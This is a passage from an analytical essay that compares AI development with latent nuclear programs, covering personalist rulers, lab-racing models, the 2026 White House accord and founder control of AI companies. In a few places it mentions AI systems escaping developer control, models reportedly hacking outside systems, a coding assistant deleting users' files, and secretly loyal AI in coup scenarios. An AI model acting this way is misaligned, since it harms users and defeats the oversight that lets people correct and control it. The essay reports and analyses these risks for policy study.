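| Agreement with a rival's foreign policy | 8 to 12 percent better | 10 to 32 percent worse |
| Crises and conflict | Fewer crises | Deterrence much less reliable |
| Preventive attack | Less reason for rivals to strike | Significant risk |
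| Rivals' own nuclear plans | Less likely to build a bomb | Arms racing |

US allies with restrained programs also came to host more American troops, presumably because Washington wanted to reassure them before they went further.

Restraint may not explain all of the sharp contrast between the columns. A country may start racing for a bomb because relations with its rival are already getting worse, in which case their votes would diverge even if the enrichment plant had no effect. Fuhrmann also acknowledges that he coded what the latent state did, while his theory depends on what its rivals believed. Even officials in the same rival government can hold different beliefs, as Israeli officials have about Iran. He therefore treats the statistics as secondary to the book's twenty case studies.

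In April 2025 Fuhrmann judged that Iran had the technology for a latent deterrent, but that some American and Israeli officials believed it was determined to build a bomb, which was leading to calls for an attack. American intelligence agencies had said publicly in March that Iran was not building a weapon. Israel attacked in June, and the United States joined in. In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (2026), Fuhrmann still considered Germany, the Netherlands and Japan well placed to gain from latency, since few foreigners think any of them has a bomb program.

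### Personalist rulers and latent programs

Latency also lets researchers study what rulers do once a dangerous capability is within reach. Researchers had disagreed about whether latent states start more military disputes than other states. *When personalism matters* (2024; in print in *Cooperation and Conflict*, March 2026) argues that they disagreed because they had grouped different kinds of regimes together. A ruler with an enrichment plant may feel safer from retaliation and so become more willing to use force. Few people around a personalist dictator would dare to question that belief.

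The article follows Weeks's design, examining pairs of countries from 1945 to 2000 to see which of them started disputes. A country counts as latent if it ran at least a laboratory-scale enrichment or reprocessing plant and had no bomb. The latency data come from a dataset introduced in Fuhrmann and Tkach's *Almost nuclear* (2015). The score for personal rule, between 0 and 1, comes from Weeks's data.

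For all regimes together, becoming latent raises the predicted chance of starting a dispute with a given country in a given year from about 1.5 in 10,000 to 2.1 in 10,000. That is an increase of some 40 percent, but the chance remains very small because most pairs of countries have nothing to fight about. When the effect of latency is allowed to vary with the personalism score, it grows as the score rises, but it is statistically significant only above a score of about 0.66, and only at the lenient 10 percent level. The article concludes that personalist regimes drive the link between latency and conflict.

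"Drive" is a strong word for this evidence. Less personalist regimes may also have an effect that the article failed to detect. Only about thirty countries have ever had the technology, and most of them were not personalist dictatorships, so a handful of governments must account for much of the result. In one of the article's checks, the key estimate narrowly misses statistical significance even at the 10 percent level. But the result holds in a stricter analysis that compares each pair of countries with itself over time, which rules out explanations based on permanent features such as location.

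The article also finds that personalist regimes are more likely to be latent in the first place, with a predicted probability in a given year of about 9.9 percent, compared with 5.3 percent for other regimes. The article calls this pursuing latency, but the variable records whether a country was running a plant, which is not quite the same as seeking one. More importantly, the variable does not separate hedgers from rulers on their way to a bomb, who normally have to pass through latency first. Way and Weeks had already found that personalist regimes pursue the bomb more often, so this could be the same pattern at an earlier stage.

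It is therefore unclear whether personalist rulers want latency for its own sake, and the article leaves that question to future research. One direct test would combine the personalism score with Fuhrmann's distinction between restrained and unrestrained programs. The result would matter for AI because it would show whether rulers whom nobody can check are able to stop once they have a capability or tend to keep going.

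### What AI shares with a latent nuclear program

Nuclear technology and AI both have civilian and military uses, but these are harder to separate in AI. Klyman and Piliero, in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024), point out that a country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium. They go too far in saying that these steps have no peaceful purpose, since Japan separates plutonium to use as fuel. Still, an inspector who finds 90 percent enriched uranium in a country with only ordinary power reactors has good reason to be alarmed. AI offers no such warning sign, because the model that helps a chemist design a drug could, unmodified, help a terrorist design a nerve agent.

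Latency is a closer comparison than a bomb program mainly because it builds up gradually. A state goes from a few centrifuges to many and then to a stockpile, and at each stage its rivals have to decide how worried to be. Research from the Carnegie Endowment (2017) found that states get the most bargaining power from a middle level of capability, around the point where they can produce bomb material. At that level, both the threat to build a weapon and the promise not to are believable. AI developers may also pass through a middle level, but probably much faster. A large centrifuge plant took fifteen years on average, while DeepSeek needed four months to follow OpenAI's first reasoning model.

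Rivals also face a similar problem in judging intentions, since a data center looks the same from outside whatever it is running. Visible activity seems to worry rivals more than underlying ability does. Fuhrmann notes that in the early 1980s Belgium could plausibly have built a bomb as fast as Argentina, but only Argentina was working on enrichment and worrying other governments.

Latent nuclear states can reassure others by inviting inspectors and by avoiding work that is useful only for building a bomb. Hardly any step in AI development is useful only for causing harm, so a government that wants to show restraint has little it can publicly give up. If Fuhrmann is right that latency is much safer when others can see restraint, rival AI powers may treat each other as unrestrained even when both are holding back.

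Breakout time could be far shorter in AI. A country with enriched uranium still has to build a weapon, whereas an intelligence agency with access to a capable model could start using it for hacking the same day. Safeguards might not add much delay, because a user can remove them cheaply by training the model further on dangerous data, as Klyman and Piliero observe. The agreement with Iran was meant to give diplomats a year, but it is hard to see how any agreement could put that much time between having a powerful model and misusing it.

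### Why it is harder to stop halfway in AI

Bomb material is hard to make and fairly easy to count, so inspectors can track it. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent in AI, but a finished model is a computer file, and anyone who obtains it can copy it.

A nuclear test also settles whether a country has built a bomb. After North Korea's first test in 2006, nobody could describe it as latent. A public test is not essential, since Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, yet it either has them or does not. Dangerous AI has no such dividing line. Experts could disagree for years about whether a country had built it, and each government could keep denying that it had.

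Stopping is also much more expensive in AI, so the fact that most states capable of building nuclear weapons have not done so is weak evidence that AI developers would stop short too. Hymans, in *Theories of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), found that only about a fifth of capable states had built them. On Fuhrmann's narrower definition of capability, the figure is about three in ten. Japan loses no electricity sales by not building a bomb, but AI can be sold at every stage of development. A company that stopped improving its models would lose customers to competitors that carried on, and its government might fear losing an economic advantage. Companies are also doing most of the building. By Klyman and Piliero's count, they produced 51 notable machine learning models in 2023, while governments produced two.

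AI can also become dangerous before anyone decides to build a weapon. A civilian nuclear program can cause a terrible accident, as the Chernobyl reactor did in 1986, but a nuclear explosion requires a weapon that somebody has decided to build. A dangerous AI system could escape its developers' control during testing, or a commercial model could give criminals abilities that nobody intended to provide.

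In a 2024 talk about his book, Fuhrmann said that latency is, on balance, good for efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, because it gives worried countries a way to hedge without building a bomb. With AI, hedging may itself create much of the danger. A ruler who built the most capable systems possible but put off deciding whether to use them as weapons would already be exposing everyone else to the risk of an accident.

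### The argument over nuclear models for AI

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both pointed to the IAEA as a model for an international AI body. The agency inspects civilian plants to make sure nuclear material does not reach weapons programs. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) rejects copying the agency but rates its inspections as a great success, except in Iraq in the late 1980s.

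Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn make a fuller case against the comparison in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They argue that AI has uses across the whole economy and requires no input that suppliers can withhold. The nuclear system works like a cartel of countries that control the necessary materials. They argue that a similar cartel for chips would leak, and cite reports of large-scale smuggling into China. They also argue that even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while AI becomes more useful by degrees. They would rather extend the work of existing regulators and standards bodies, such as those for medicines and aviation.

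The claim about binary value is a persuasive objection to comparing AI with finished bombs, but a much weaker one to comparing it with latency. The Carnegie research rejects dividing states into those with arsenals and those with nothing. Horowitz and Kahn cite the 2025 strikes on Iran as evidence of how much possessing a bomb matters, but Iran did not have one, and its enemies attacked plants that brought it closer. Horowitz and Kahn could answer that the plants mattered only because they could lead to a bomb, and AI may have no equivalent final step. They accept that superintelligence might be such a step, by giving whoever built it first a lasting advantage, but they consider this unproven.

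Their other two objections, which are about control, are largely right, because an agency that tracks material cannot stop the spread of something that people can copy. But we cannot infer from this how governments will behave. A ruler can fear a rival's progress, and advisers can be too afraid to correct that ruler, whether the technology depends on uranium or on chips. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, offers a related reply, treating the nuclear arms race as a warning that unchecked competition in AI would speed the spread of unsafe technology. This is the best defense of the comparison, but it only justifies borrowing a particular lesson where the same pressures are at work, not importing the whole nuclear system.

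Governments can also agree on conduct when they cannot control a technology. Klyman and Piliero, who are skeptical of nuclear analogies, point to the Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Both navies kept their ships but accepted rules about operating close to each other and agreed to warn each other of dangerous maneuvers. Klyman and Piliero suggest similar warnings before large AI training runs. These would give governments a way to show restraint in AI, which they otherwise lack, though they would not make the models any safer.

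## Who decides when private companies build the technology?

Naval officers follow rules like those in the Incidents at Sea Agreement because their governments order them to, but a warning before a large AI training run would have to come from a company. The research on dictators does not cover this situation because it assumes that the head of government is in command. When Saddam Hussein wanted a bomb, the scientists, laboratories and budget all belonged to the state. A president who wants to speed up or slow down AI has to get companies to change their plans.

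A theory about which leaders start wars has to explain what a leader wants and whether anyone can refuse. A theory about which leaders race toward AI also has to explain how much the leader's wishes affect what developers do. If they have little effect, regime type would barely help predict which countries race, even if personalist rulers wanted advanced AI as badly as they wanted nuclear weapons.

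Regime type may also affect how much influence a leader has over companies. A ruler whom no court can overrule can put more pressure on them, but private investment is typically low in personalist regimes, so such a ruler may have a smaller industry to influence.

### What Washington and Beijing can make developers do

The American and Chinese governments can both put pressure on their developers, but in different ways.

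| Lever | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Export controls limit sales to China, but officials do not normally decide which American company gets chips | Regulators can tell companies which chips to avoid, as they did with some Nvidia models in 2025 |
| Procurement | Defense contracts, worth up to $200 million each for four developers in 2025 | Purchases by ministries, local governments and state-owned companies |
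| Licensing | No licensing law, but a voluntary review and, in 2026, export controls on particular models | Security assessment and registration before many public AI services can launch |
| Party control | None | Party committees inside companies, and small state shareholdings that can carry a board seat |
| Security law | Emergency powers over production, which companies can challenge in court | A legal duty to assist state intelligence work, with no independent court to appeal to |

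The United States and China differ mainly in what happens when a company refuses a government demand. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department labeled the company a supply-chain risk, Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge temporarily blocked the measure. A Chinese developer in a similar dispute would have no comparable court to turn to, and party members might already sit in its management. The national leader's character is therefore likely to matter more for AI in China than in the United States.

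American policy still depends a good deal on the president. Trump's order on voluntary reviews came 17 months after he revoked Biden's order. PPC Land (2026) describes this reversal as a full circle. The bills in Congress that would require approval for new models would make it harder for one person to drop such reviews.

Most of these tools work better for stopping a company than for speeding it up. One order can keep a model off the market, but a $200 million contract hardly changes the plans of a company that spends many billions a year. The Chinese government can do more to speed companies up, through state funds and subsidized computing, though American export controls limit the chips it can allocate. A ruler who wants faster AI development may therefore affect its pace less than one who wants to slow it down could. Nuclear weapons programs, by contrast, usually did not exist without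 the ruler's order.

### Why profit changes the comparison

In February 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned a combined $650 billion in capital spending for the year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026). By the end of July, the big technology companies were expected to spend $745 billion, according to Morales's *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (2026). The $745 billion is about a thousand times North Korea's estimated yearly spending on nuclear weapons.

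The companies have also promised to spend far more in later years. Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion in future commitments by those four companies and Oracle, according to a Chinese technology news report, IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026). Leases make up $1.3 trillion of this and other purchases $1.9 trillion. Alphabet has committed over $1 trillion, nearly eight times its figure a year earlier. Meta has committed more than $800 billion, almost half of it for data center leases that have not yet begun and run for up to 30 years. Not all of this is for AI, since Meta's total includes consumer devices and Alphabet's and Amazon's include licensed content. The companies also define their commitments differently. But even a much smaller total would be hard to cancel, and a company that owes rent on data centers until the 2050s has a strong reason to keep finding uses for them.

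An AI company can expect to profit from many of the small steps toward dangerous AI, so developers would have a reason to move quickly even if every government were cautious. Theories of war also include material gain as a motive, since a victor may seize land or oil. But fighting uses up wealth before any victory, and individual battles don't bring in income, so a ruler who decides against a war normally saves money.

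Companies can also profit from some kinds of care. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that competition should lead AI companies to spend heavily on preventing many types of accident, because a safer product is often a better one. A coding assistant that deletes users' files, for example, will not sell. The paper argues that companies neglect rare catastrophes, and cites reports of leading developers rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. Customers can stop buying a product after it fails them, but they cannot tell which of two companies is slightly more likely to cause a disaster.

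### How a contest and a shared danger speed up three labs

Not all of this speed comes from rivalry, and the economist Li Gan has tried to estimate how much does. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three labs during a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent, and the rest goes to serving customers.

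The three labs in the model hurry for two reasons. First, they compete for a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning it. Second, each lab ignores the hazard externality, the part of the catastrophe risk from its speed that falls on others. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the stakes of all three, but each lab considers only its own loss, a third of the total.

Waiting usually reduces the danger in the model because it gives safety research more time. Gan therefore asks how much one more month has to reduce the danger before a lab will accept the delay. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of a catastrophe when the numbers are small. If the labs could agree on a common rule, the delay would be worthwhile whenever it cut the hazard by more than *r*, the monthly cost of receiving their rewards later. A lab racing against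 others demands a much larger reduction:

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

Here *N* is the number of labs, κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The first term is *r* multiplied by *N* because, with three labs for example, each counts only a third of the loss and so needs three times the reduction in hazard to accept a delay. The second term comes from the contest between labs. With *r* at 0.25 percent a month, three labs, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the first term is 0.75 percent and the second is 7.5 percent. A racing lab accepts a month's delay only if the delay cuts the hazard by about 8.3 percentage points, 33 times what the common rule would require.

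The table shows what happens to the race when Gan removes one force or both. (The 37 months follow from his formula for arrival dates.)

| Scenario | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No hazard externality, contest remains | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest, hazard externality remains | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
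| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule. If Gan removes the hazard externality first, removing the contest then closes only 39 percent. The average over the two orders is 65 percent. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other, so a lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger will take much bigger risks for the same prize.

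Gan took the 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies as inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing labs put half of their computing power into research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that share. The model shows that if labs race this fast and the danger is this high, the hazard externality and impatience for rewards are too weak to explain the racing. It does not show that labs will race this fast. The 69 months is a result of the model, but it depends on the same assumptions.

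The conclusion about the contest also depends on how dangerous AI is. When Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe at full speed from 75 to 25 percent, the contest's average share of the gap falls to 44 percent, and the hazard externality explains more. If the chance is below about 12 percent, the assumed race is not an equilibrium, however strong the contest. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates are not conditional on a full-speed takeoff, so his should be higher, but the difference between 10 and 75 percent is large.

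In the model, the labs' goals don't include income from customers during the takeoff period, although that income pays for much of the real spending. This helps explain why the common rule nearly stops capability research, because a lab in the model loses little by waiting five years. A real company with $800 billion in commitments could go bankrupt if it waited that long.

### Whether more companies make the race worse

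In Gan's model, adding labs speeds up the race. Two labs would use 11 percent of their computing power for capability research, and four would use 95 percent, the most the model allows. Each added lab brings its own computing power, so the industry's total grows.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point. In their model, firms share a fixed pool of resources, and each splits its part between speed and safety. With more firms, more of the pool goes to speed, and the chance of a catastrophe rises. A firm can expect to gain from developing artificial general intelligence only if the number of firms is below a critical level, but firms keep racing above that level even though the expected value of success is negative. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor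 speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm that had dropped out as much as one that had stayed in, so each may as well try to win.

The number of competing firms affects what governments should do about chips. Giving each firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence closer, but the effect on risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical number. Below it, extra resources can make the race safer because firms have enough for both speed and safety. Restricting computing power could therefore make the race more dangerous when there are few firms.

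The models differ on whether one careful firm can slow the rest. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should slow down if a firm can convincingly commit to caution. In Gan's main scenario, rivals slow down only partly. If one of the three labs cuts its research to the level a common rule would require, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and risk falls about a quarter as much as it would if all three followed the rule.

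The finding that more firms are worse depends on how the danger arises. Polborn's earlier paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), uses a model in which two competitors are the worst case and additional ones reduce recklessness. In that model, the risk depends only on the least careful competitor, and a small increase in power is less likely to decide who wins when there are more rivals. The model would fit a danger that appears only when some system passes a certain threshold. If every project can fail separately, each additional company adds another chance of an accident, and Gan's approach fits better. Merging AI companies therefore would not clearly improve safety, and it would concentrate power in fewer executives.

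### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for AI). The company signers were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

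The accord asks companies that train and deploy the most advanced models to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes in detail:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry
- an internal team that checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems
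- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, although Trump called it "morally binding". Several companies were already doing some of what they agreed to. On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

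The accord does not limit how fast a company develops AI, so in Gan's model each lab gains as much as before from speeding up, and the race does not slow. Better audits could still reduce risk by leading labs to do more safety work. When Gan raises the safety share from 5 to 25 percent at every lab, the chance of a catastrophe falls from 75 to about 54 percent. But the labs respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their computing power, which cancels some of the benefit. The same safety share under a common rule would lower the risk to about 4 percent.

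This probably exaggerates how much the labs would speed up. Devoting 25 percent to safety and 75 percent to research leaves nothing for customers, and no real company could run that way for long. The model also omits the possibility that a company delays a release to fix a serious fault found by an auditor. OpenAI, for example, halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing. But the accord does not require such delays, and a rival can use them to catch up.

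The signing also shows how a president can affect the pace of AI without ordering anything. Trump had enough influence to bring the heads of competing companies together. He had promised that morning never to stifle the technology's growth, and he chose to ask for audits but not for slower development. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei, who had called for slower development, described the accord as only "a start".

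### Founders as unchecked leaders

If company leaders set the pace, the findings about unchecked rulers may apply to them. Weeks sorts dictatorships by who can remove the leader, and we can ask who can remove the leader of an AI company. Zuckerberg owns only about an eighth of Meta but holds around 60 percent of the votes, because his shares carry extra votes. Musk controls SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half the votes at its parent company, Alphabet, although neither is chief executive.

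OpenAI and Anthropic have stronger formal checks than Meta, where shareholders cannot dismiss Zuckerberg. A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's board, and a trust with no financial stake in Anthropic can choose most of the company's directors. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but brought him back within days after nearly all of the staff threatened to leave.

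Founders also resemble personalist rulers in how they reach the top. Most people who bet everything on an unproven company fail, so those who come to run a very large one are likely to be unusually bold, lucky or both. People who manage to seize power in a country tend to have similar qualities. A founder who succeeded by ignoring cautious advice may also have learned to distrust it.

Part of the index that Way and Weeks used to measure personal rule would also work for a company. We could ask whether promotion depends on the founder's favor, whether the founder picks the directors, and whether the board approves whatever the founder wants. But half of their questions concern armed force, and a founder has no security police and cannot jail an engineer who objects. Founders also lack the military training that, in Weeks's account, helps make strongmen so quick to use force.

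Employees who are free to quit can also speak up about risks. On the day of the accord, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The warnings did not change the executives' minds, but the executives did hear them, and the public later did too. In a personalist dictatorship, the people who saw the problem might never have dared to mention it.

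Another difference is that courts may make a company compensate the victims of a disaster it causes, while a ruler seldom has to. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another model in which firms race despite expecting to lose by it, finds that well-designed liability could deter them from deploying unsafe systems. Liability could deter firms even from taking existential risks, which would leave nobody to sue, because the same faults also cause smaller disasters and a developer cannot tell in advance which kind it will get. Securities law also requires companies to tell investors about risks. This does not necessarily deter investors, since Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in a leaked prospectus that also set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

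Investors are a weaker check when a founder controls the vote. In April 2026, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft all announced higher spending. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta's shares fell more than 6 percent in after-hours trading, while Alphabet's rose almost 7 percent. Zuckerberg could disregard the fall because he had voting control, and Meta's commitments were above $800 billion by October. But investors had rewarded Alphabet for doing much the same, so a chief executive without voting control might also have kept increasing spending.

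A rough comparison suggests that founder control does not drive the spending. Founders hold a majority of the votes at Alphabet and Meta, but not at Amazon or Microsoft. Yet Bloomberg Government found that each of the four planned to spend about as much in 2026 as in the previous three years combined, or more. We would expect this if competition pushes every company in the same direction, whoever is in charge. But four companies are a very small sample, and a founder's personality could matter more in decisions to cut safety tests than in decisions to build data centers.

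One reckless founder could also make other companies less careful. In Polborn's model, all the players end up equally careless, and how careful they can be depends only on the player who most wants to win. If that is right, good checks at three companies would do little to make up for their absence at a fourth.

But founders, unlike personalist rulers, are subject to a government. In October 2020 Jack Ma, who controlled the Chinese payments company Ant Group, publicly criticized financial regulators. Days later the regulators stopped Ant's stock market debut, which would have been the largest ever, and in 2023 Ma gave up control of the company.

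## Would rulers who wanted the bomb want advanced AI, and could they build it?

A government that can force a founder like Jack Ma to give up control of a company can also influence what companies build. Whether a personalist ruler would push them toward the most advanced AI depends partly on motive. Way and Weeks argue that such rulers want nuclear weapons because a bomb deters foreign armies without strengthening generals who might stage a coup. If advanced AI offered the same protection, we would expect these rulers to seek it too.

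But many personalist rulers who wanted a bomb never got one. They had weakened the institutions that a large technical project needs, which might hamper an AI project too.

### How AI could protect a ruler

AI is a poorer deterrent than a bomb. A nuclear test shows everyone what the weapon can do, but a foreign general cannot easily tell how much a new model adds to an army. Demonstrating a cyberattack also shows the target which vulnerability to fix. According to Way and Weeks, even a small nuclear arsenal discourages foreign governments from covertly plotting against a regime, because they fear that a rogue faction or terrorists could get hold of a weapon if the regime collapsed. Few governments would have the same fear about a data center.

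But most dictators have more to fear at home than abroad. Way and Weeks cite research by the political scientist Milan Svolik, who found that dictators usually lose power to regime insiders or their own security forces. A nuclear weapon is of little use against either, although North Korea's may help keep its army loyal. AI can help a ruler watch officers and officials as well as protesters.

The best evidence on protest comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study of facial recognition in China. It combines news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with a database of nearly three million government contracts. After unrest in a prefecture, an administrative area below the province, the local security agencies bought more facial recognition software and more high-resolution cameras. Agencies that had bought more of the software later hired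 fewer police officers.

Showing that the software reduced unrest is harder, because police buy most of it where they expect trouble. To address this, the economists used the weather, which affects whether people gather in the streets. Weather that usually leads to unrest led to less of it in prefectures where the police had already bought more AI. AI bought by public banks, hospitals and schools made no such difference, so general modernization probably does not explain the result.

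The purchases helped the companies too. Two years after its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, or nearly 49 percent more, than it otherwise would have. Some of these were for commercial customers, and the company was three times as likely to start exporting. A ruler's fear of protest can therefore speed up a country's AI industry even if the ruler has no interest in the industry.

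Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI, or its AI industry mainly to repression. The new products were mostly small advances. Protests against Covid restrictions spread to many Chinese cities in November 2022, when the cameras were already in place. Noam Yuchtman, one of the economists, warned that autocracy can also harm innovation, since innovative people may leave and foreign investors may stay away (Laursen, in *China’s AI-Tocracy Quells Protests and Boosts AI Innovation*).

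### Why control at home may not require the best models

Much of this technology is several years old. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six surveillance, policing, welfare and military systems in six countries. In Xinjiang, the Chinese police use advanced image recognition to collect information about Uyghurs, but fairly simple rules to decide whom to detain. Moscow introduced the facial recognition system Sfera to let people pay for the metro with their faces. By 2022 the police had used it to detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. Sania and colleagues conclude that repression of this kind does not depend on highly capable models. They also found many of the same features in systems that democracies use, so buying surveillance AI does not show that a regime is personalist.

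A better model would still be useful to a censor, since language models can catch hints that a list of banned words would miss. But a model that is a year or two old can handle most censorship, because the ruler needs an advantage over citizens, not over foreign governments.

A ruler who buys AI to control citizens would want it even if no other country had it. The regime-security motive could therefore lead to a lot of surveillance without causing a race.

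Automated armed forces are the most likely exception. Hosni Mubarak lost power in Egypt in 2011 when the army would not shoot at protesters to save him. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that leaders could one day replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them. Their main concern is people seizing power, including in democracies, but automated forces would appeal just as much to a dictator who already had it. Like the bomb, these forces would give him military strength without strong generals. They would also require far more capable AI than a network of cameras does, so this version of the motive could push a ruler to pursue frontier AI.

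But an automated army would give the ruler new people to fear. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that the builders of such a system could secretly make it loyal to someone other than the ruler. Nuclear scientists were fairly safe to employ because a warhead would not help them take over the presidential palace. Engineers who controlled an automated army would be at least as dangerous as generals, and few rulers could check their code.

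The ruler might also fear the AI itself. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because they control people largely through threats, which do not work on software. The paper also expects AI to leave many citizens unemployed and angry about it. The paper's forecast has little evidence behind it so far, and a ruler could avoid part of the danger by using only simple systems. If the forecast is right, the motive that led rulers to the bomb should make them cautious about the most autonomous AI, provided they understand the risk.

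### Why these rulers start bomb programs and fail to finish them

The slides in NSI's *Psychology, Leaders and New Deterrence Dilemmas* credit the political scientists Vipin Narang and Scott Sagan with the idea of a "personalist paradox". Few people at home can stop personalist rulers from starting a nuclear program, but their bureaucracies are often too weak to complete a large industrial project, partly because these rulers promote people for loyalty rather than competence.

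The wider record of bomb programs fits this explanation. Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*, counts seven countries that started dedicated weapons projects before 1970. All of them succeeded, after about seven years on average. Ten more started after 1970. By 2012, three had succeeded, after about 17 years on average, six had failed, and Iran's case was still open. Hymans blames management for the decline. Scientists on such projects need room to think, argue and cooperate, but most of the later rulers tried to motivate them with money and fear.

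The later programs also faced export controls and inspections that the earlier ones did not. Hymans replies that these became a serious obstacle only in the 1990s, about twenty years after the slowdown began. He also notes that China succeeded during a famine while oil-rich Iraq and Libya failed, so money is not the main explanation. Seventeen programs are too few to separate all the possible causes, but the individual histories show how bad management harmed the programs.

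Pressure to go faster slowed down Iraq's centrifuge program. In 1987 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, asked the head of the centrifuge team, Mahdi Obeidi, how long it would take to get the first machine running. Obeidi thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so, and answered one. Kamel gave him 45 days. The team rushed, and the expensive rotor cracked on its first test. Kamel also made scientists compete by repeating work that others had already done, and demanded technical changes that made earlier work useless.

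The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer traces the problem further back, to how personalist rulers stay in power. Such rulers weaken formal institutions so that nobody else can use them, and then lack the means to plan and check complicated work (Braut-Hegghammer 2016, *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*). Her *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons* describes Saddam as having fragmented the Iraqi state and Muammar Gaddafi as having dismantled Libya's.

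In Iraq this meant that agencies competed and blamed one another, and scientists spent whole days in meetings about whose fault the delays were. Libya had so few scientists that it could not dismiss those who did not come to work. It hired Egyptians, some of whom went on strike during a conflict between Libya and Egypt in 1977. Sand clogged the pipes of Libya's research reactor because nobody could filter the cooling water properly.

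Neither ruler knew how badly his nuclear program was going. In 1985 leading Iraqi scientists promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990, without saying what it would be. By 1987 the scientists knew they would miss the deadline, but nobody would tell him. When they could no longer hide the delay, they blamed an agency that Kamel ran, and Saddam put Kamel in charge of the whole program. In the autumn of 1990 Kamel falsely told Saddam that Iraq was on the threshold of having a bomb.

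Historians of the program disagree about how close Iraq came to a bomb. Hymans thinks that Kamel had ruined the program and that it had collapsed from within before the 1991 Gulf War. Braut-Hegghammer thinks it was starting to make progress after the reorganization, partly because Kamel ignored Saddam's rule against seeking foreign help and bought equipment in Germany. She thinks Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait. If she is right, a personalist regime can manage a program badly and still succeed, provided it has enough time and can buy what it cannot make.

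### Personalist rulers who succeeded

Some of the most personalist rulers did get the bomb, so one-man rule alone does not explain failure.

| Ruler | Management of the program | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stalin, Soviet Union | Physicists kept much of their professional autonomy | First test in 1949 |
| Mao, China | Nie Rongzhen, a gifted organizer, had considerable freedom | First test in 1964 |
| The Kims, North Korea | Heavy spending over decades, even during famine | Failed test in 2006, but a working arsenal later |
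| Saddam Hussein, Iraq | Rival agencies and impossible deadlines | No weapons-grade uranium of its own by the 1991 war |
| Gaddafi, Libya | Very weak institutions and too few scientists | Much of the equipment still in its crates in 2003 |

Way and Weeks distinguish personalist rule from weak administration, citing Stalin as a ruler who dominated a state with a developed bureaucracy. China is a less clear example, since Hymans argues that its program did poorly when Mao interfered with the party and well when the party kept him away. The Carnegie Endowment's account of the book on which Hymans based his essay gives much of the credit to Nie, who produced a test after about five years.

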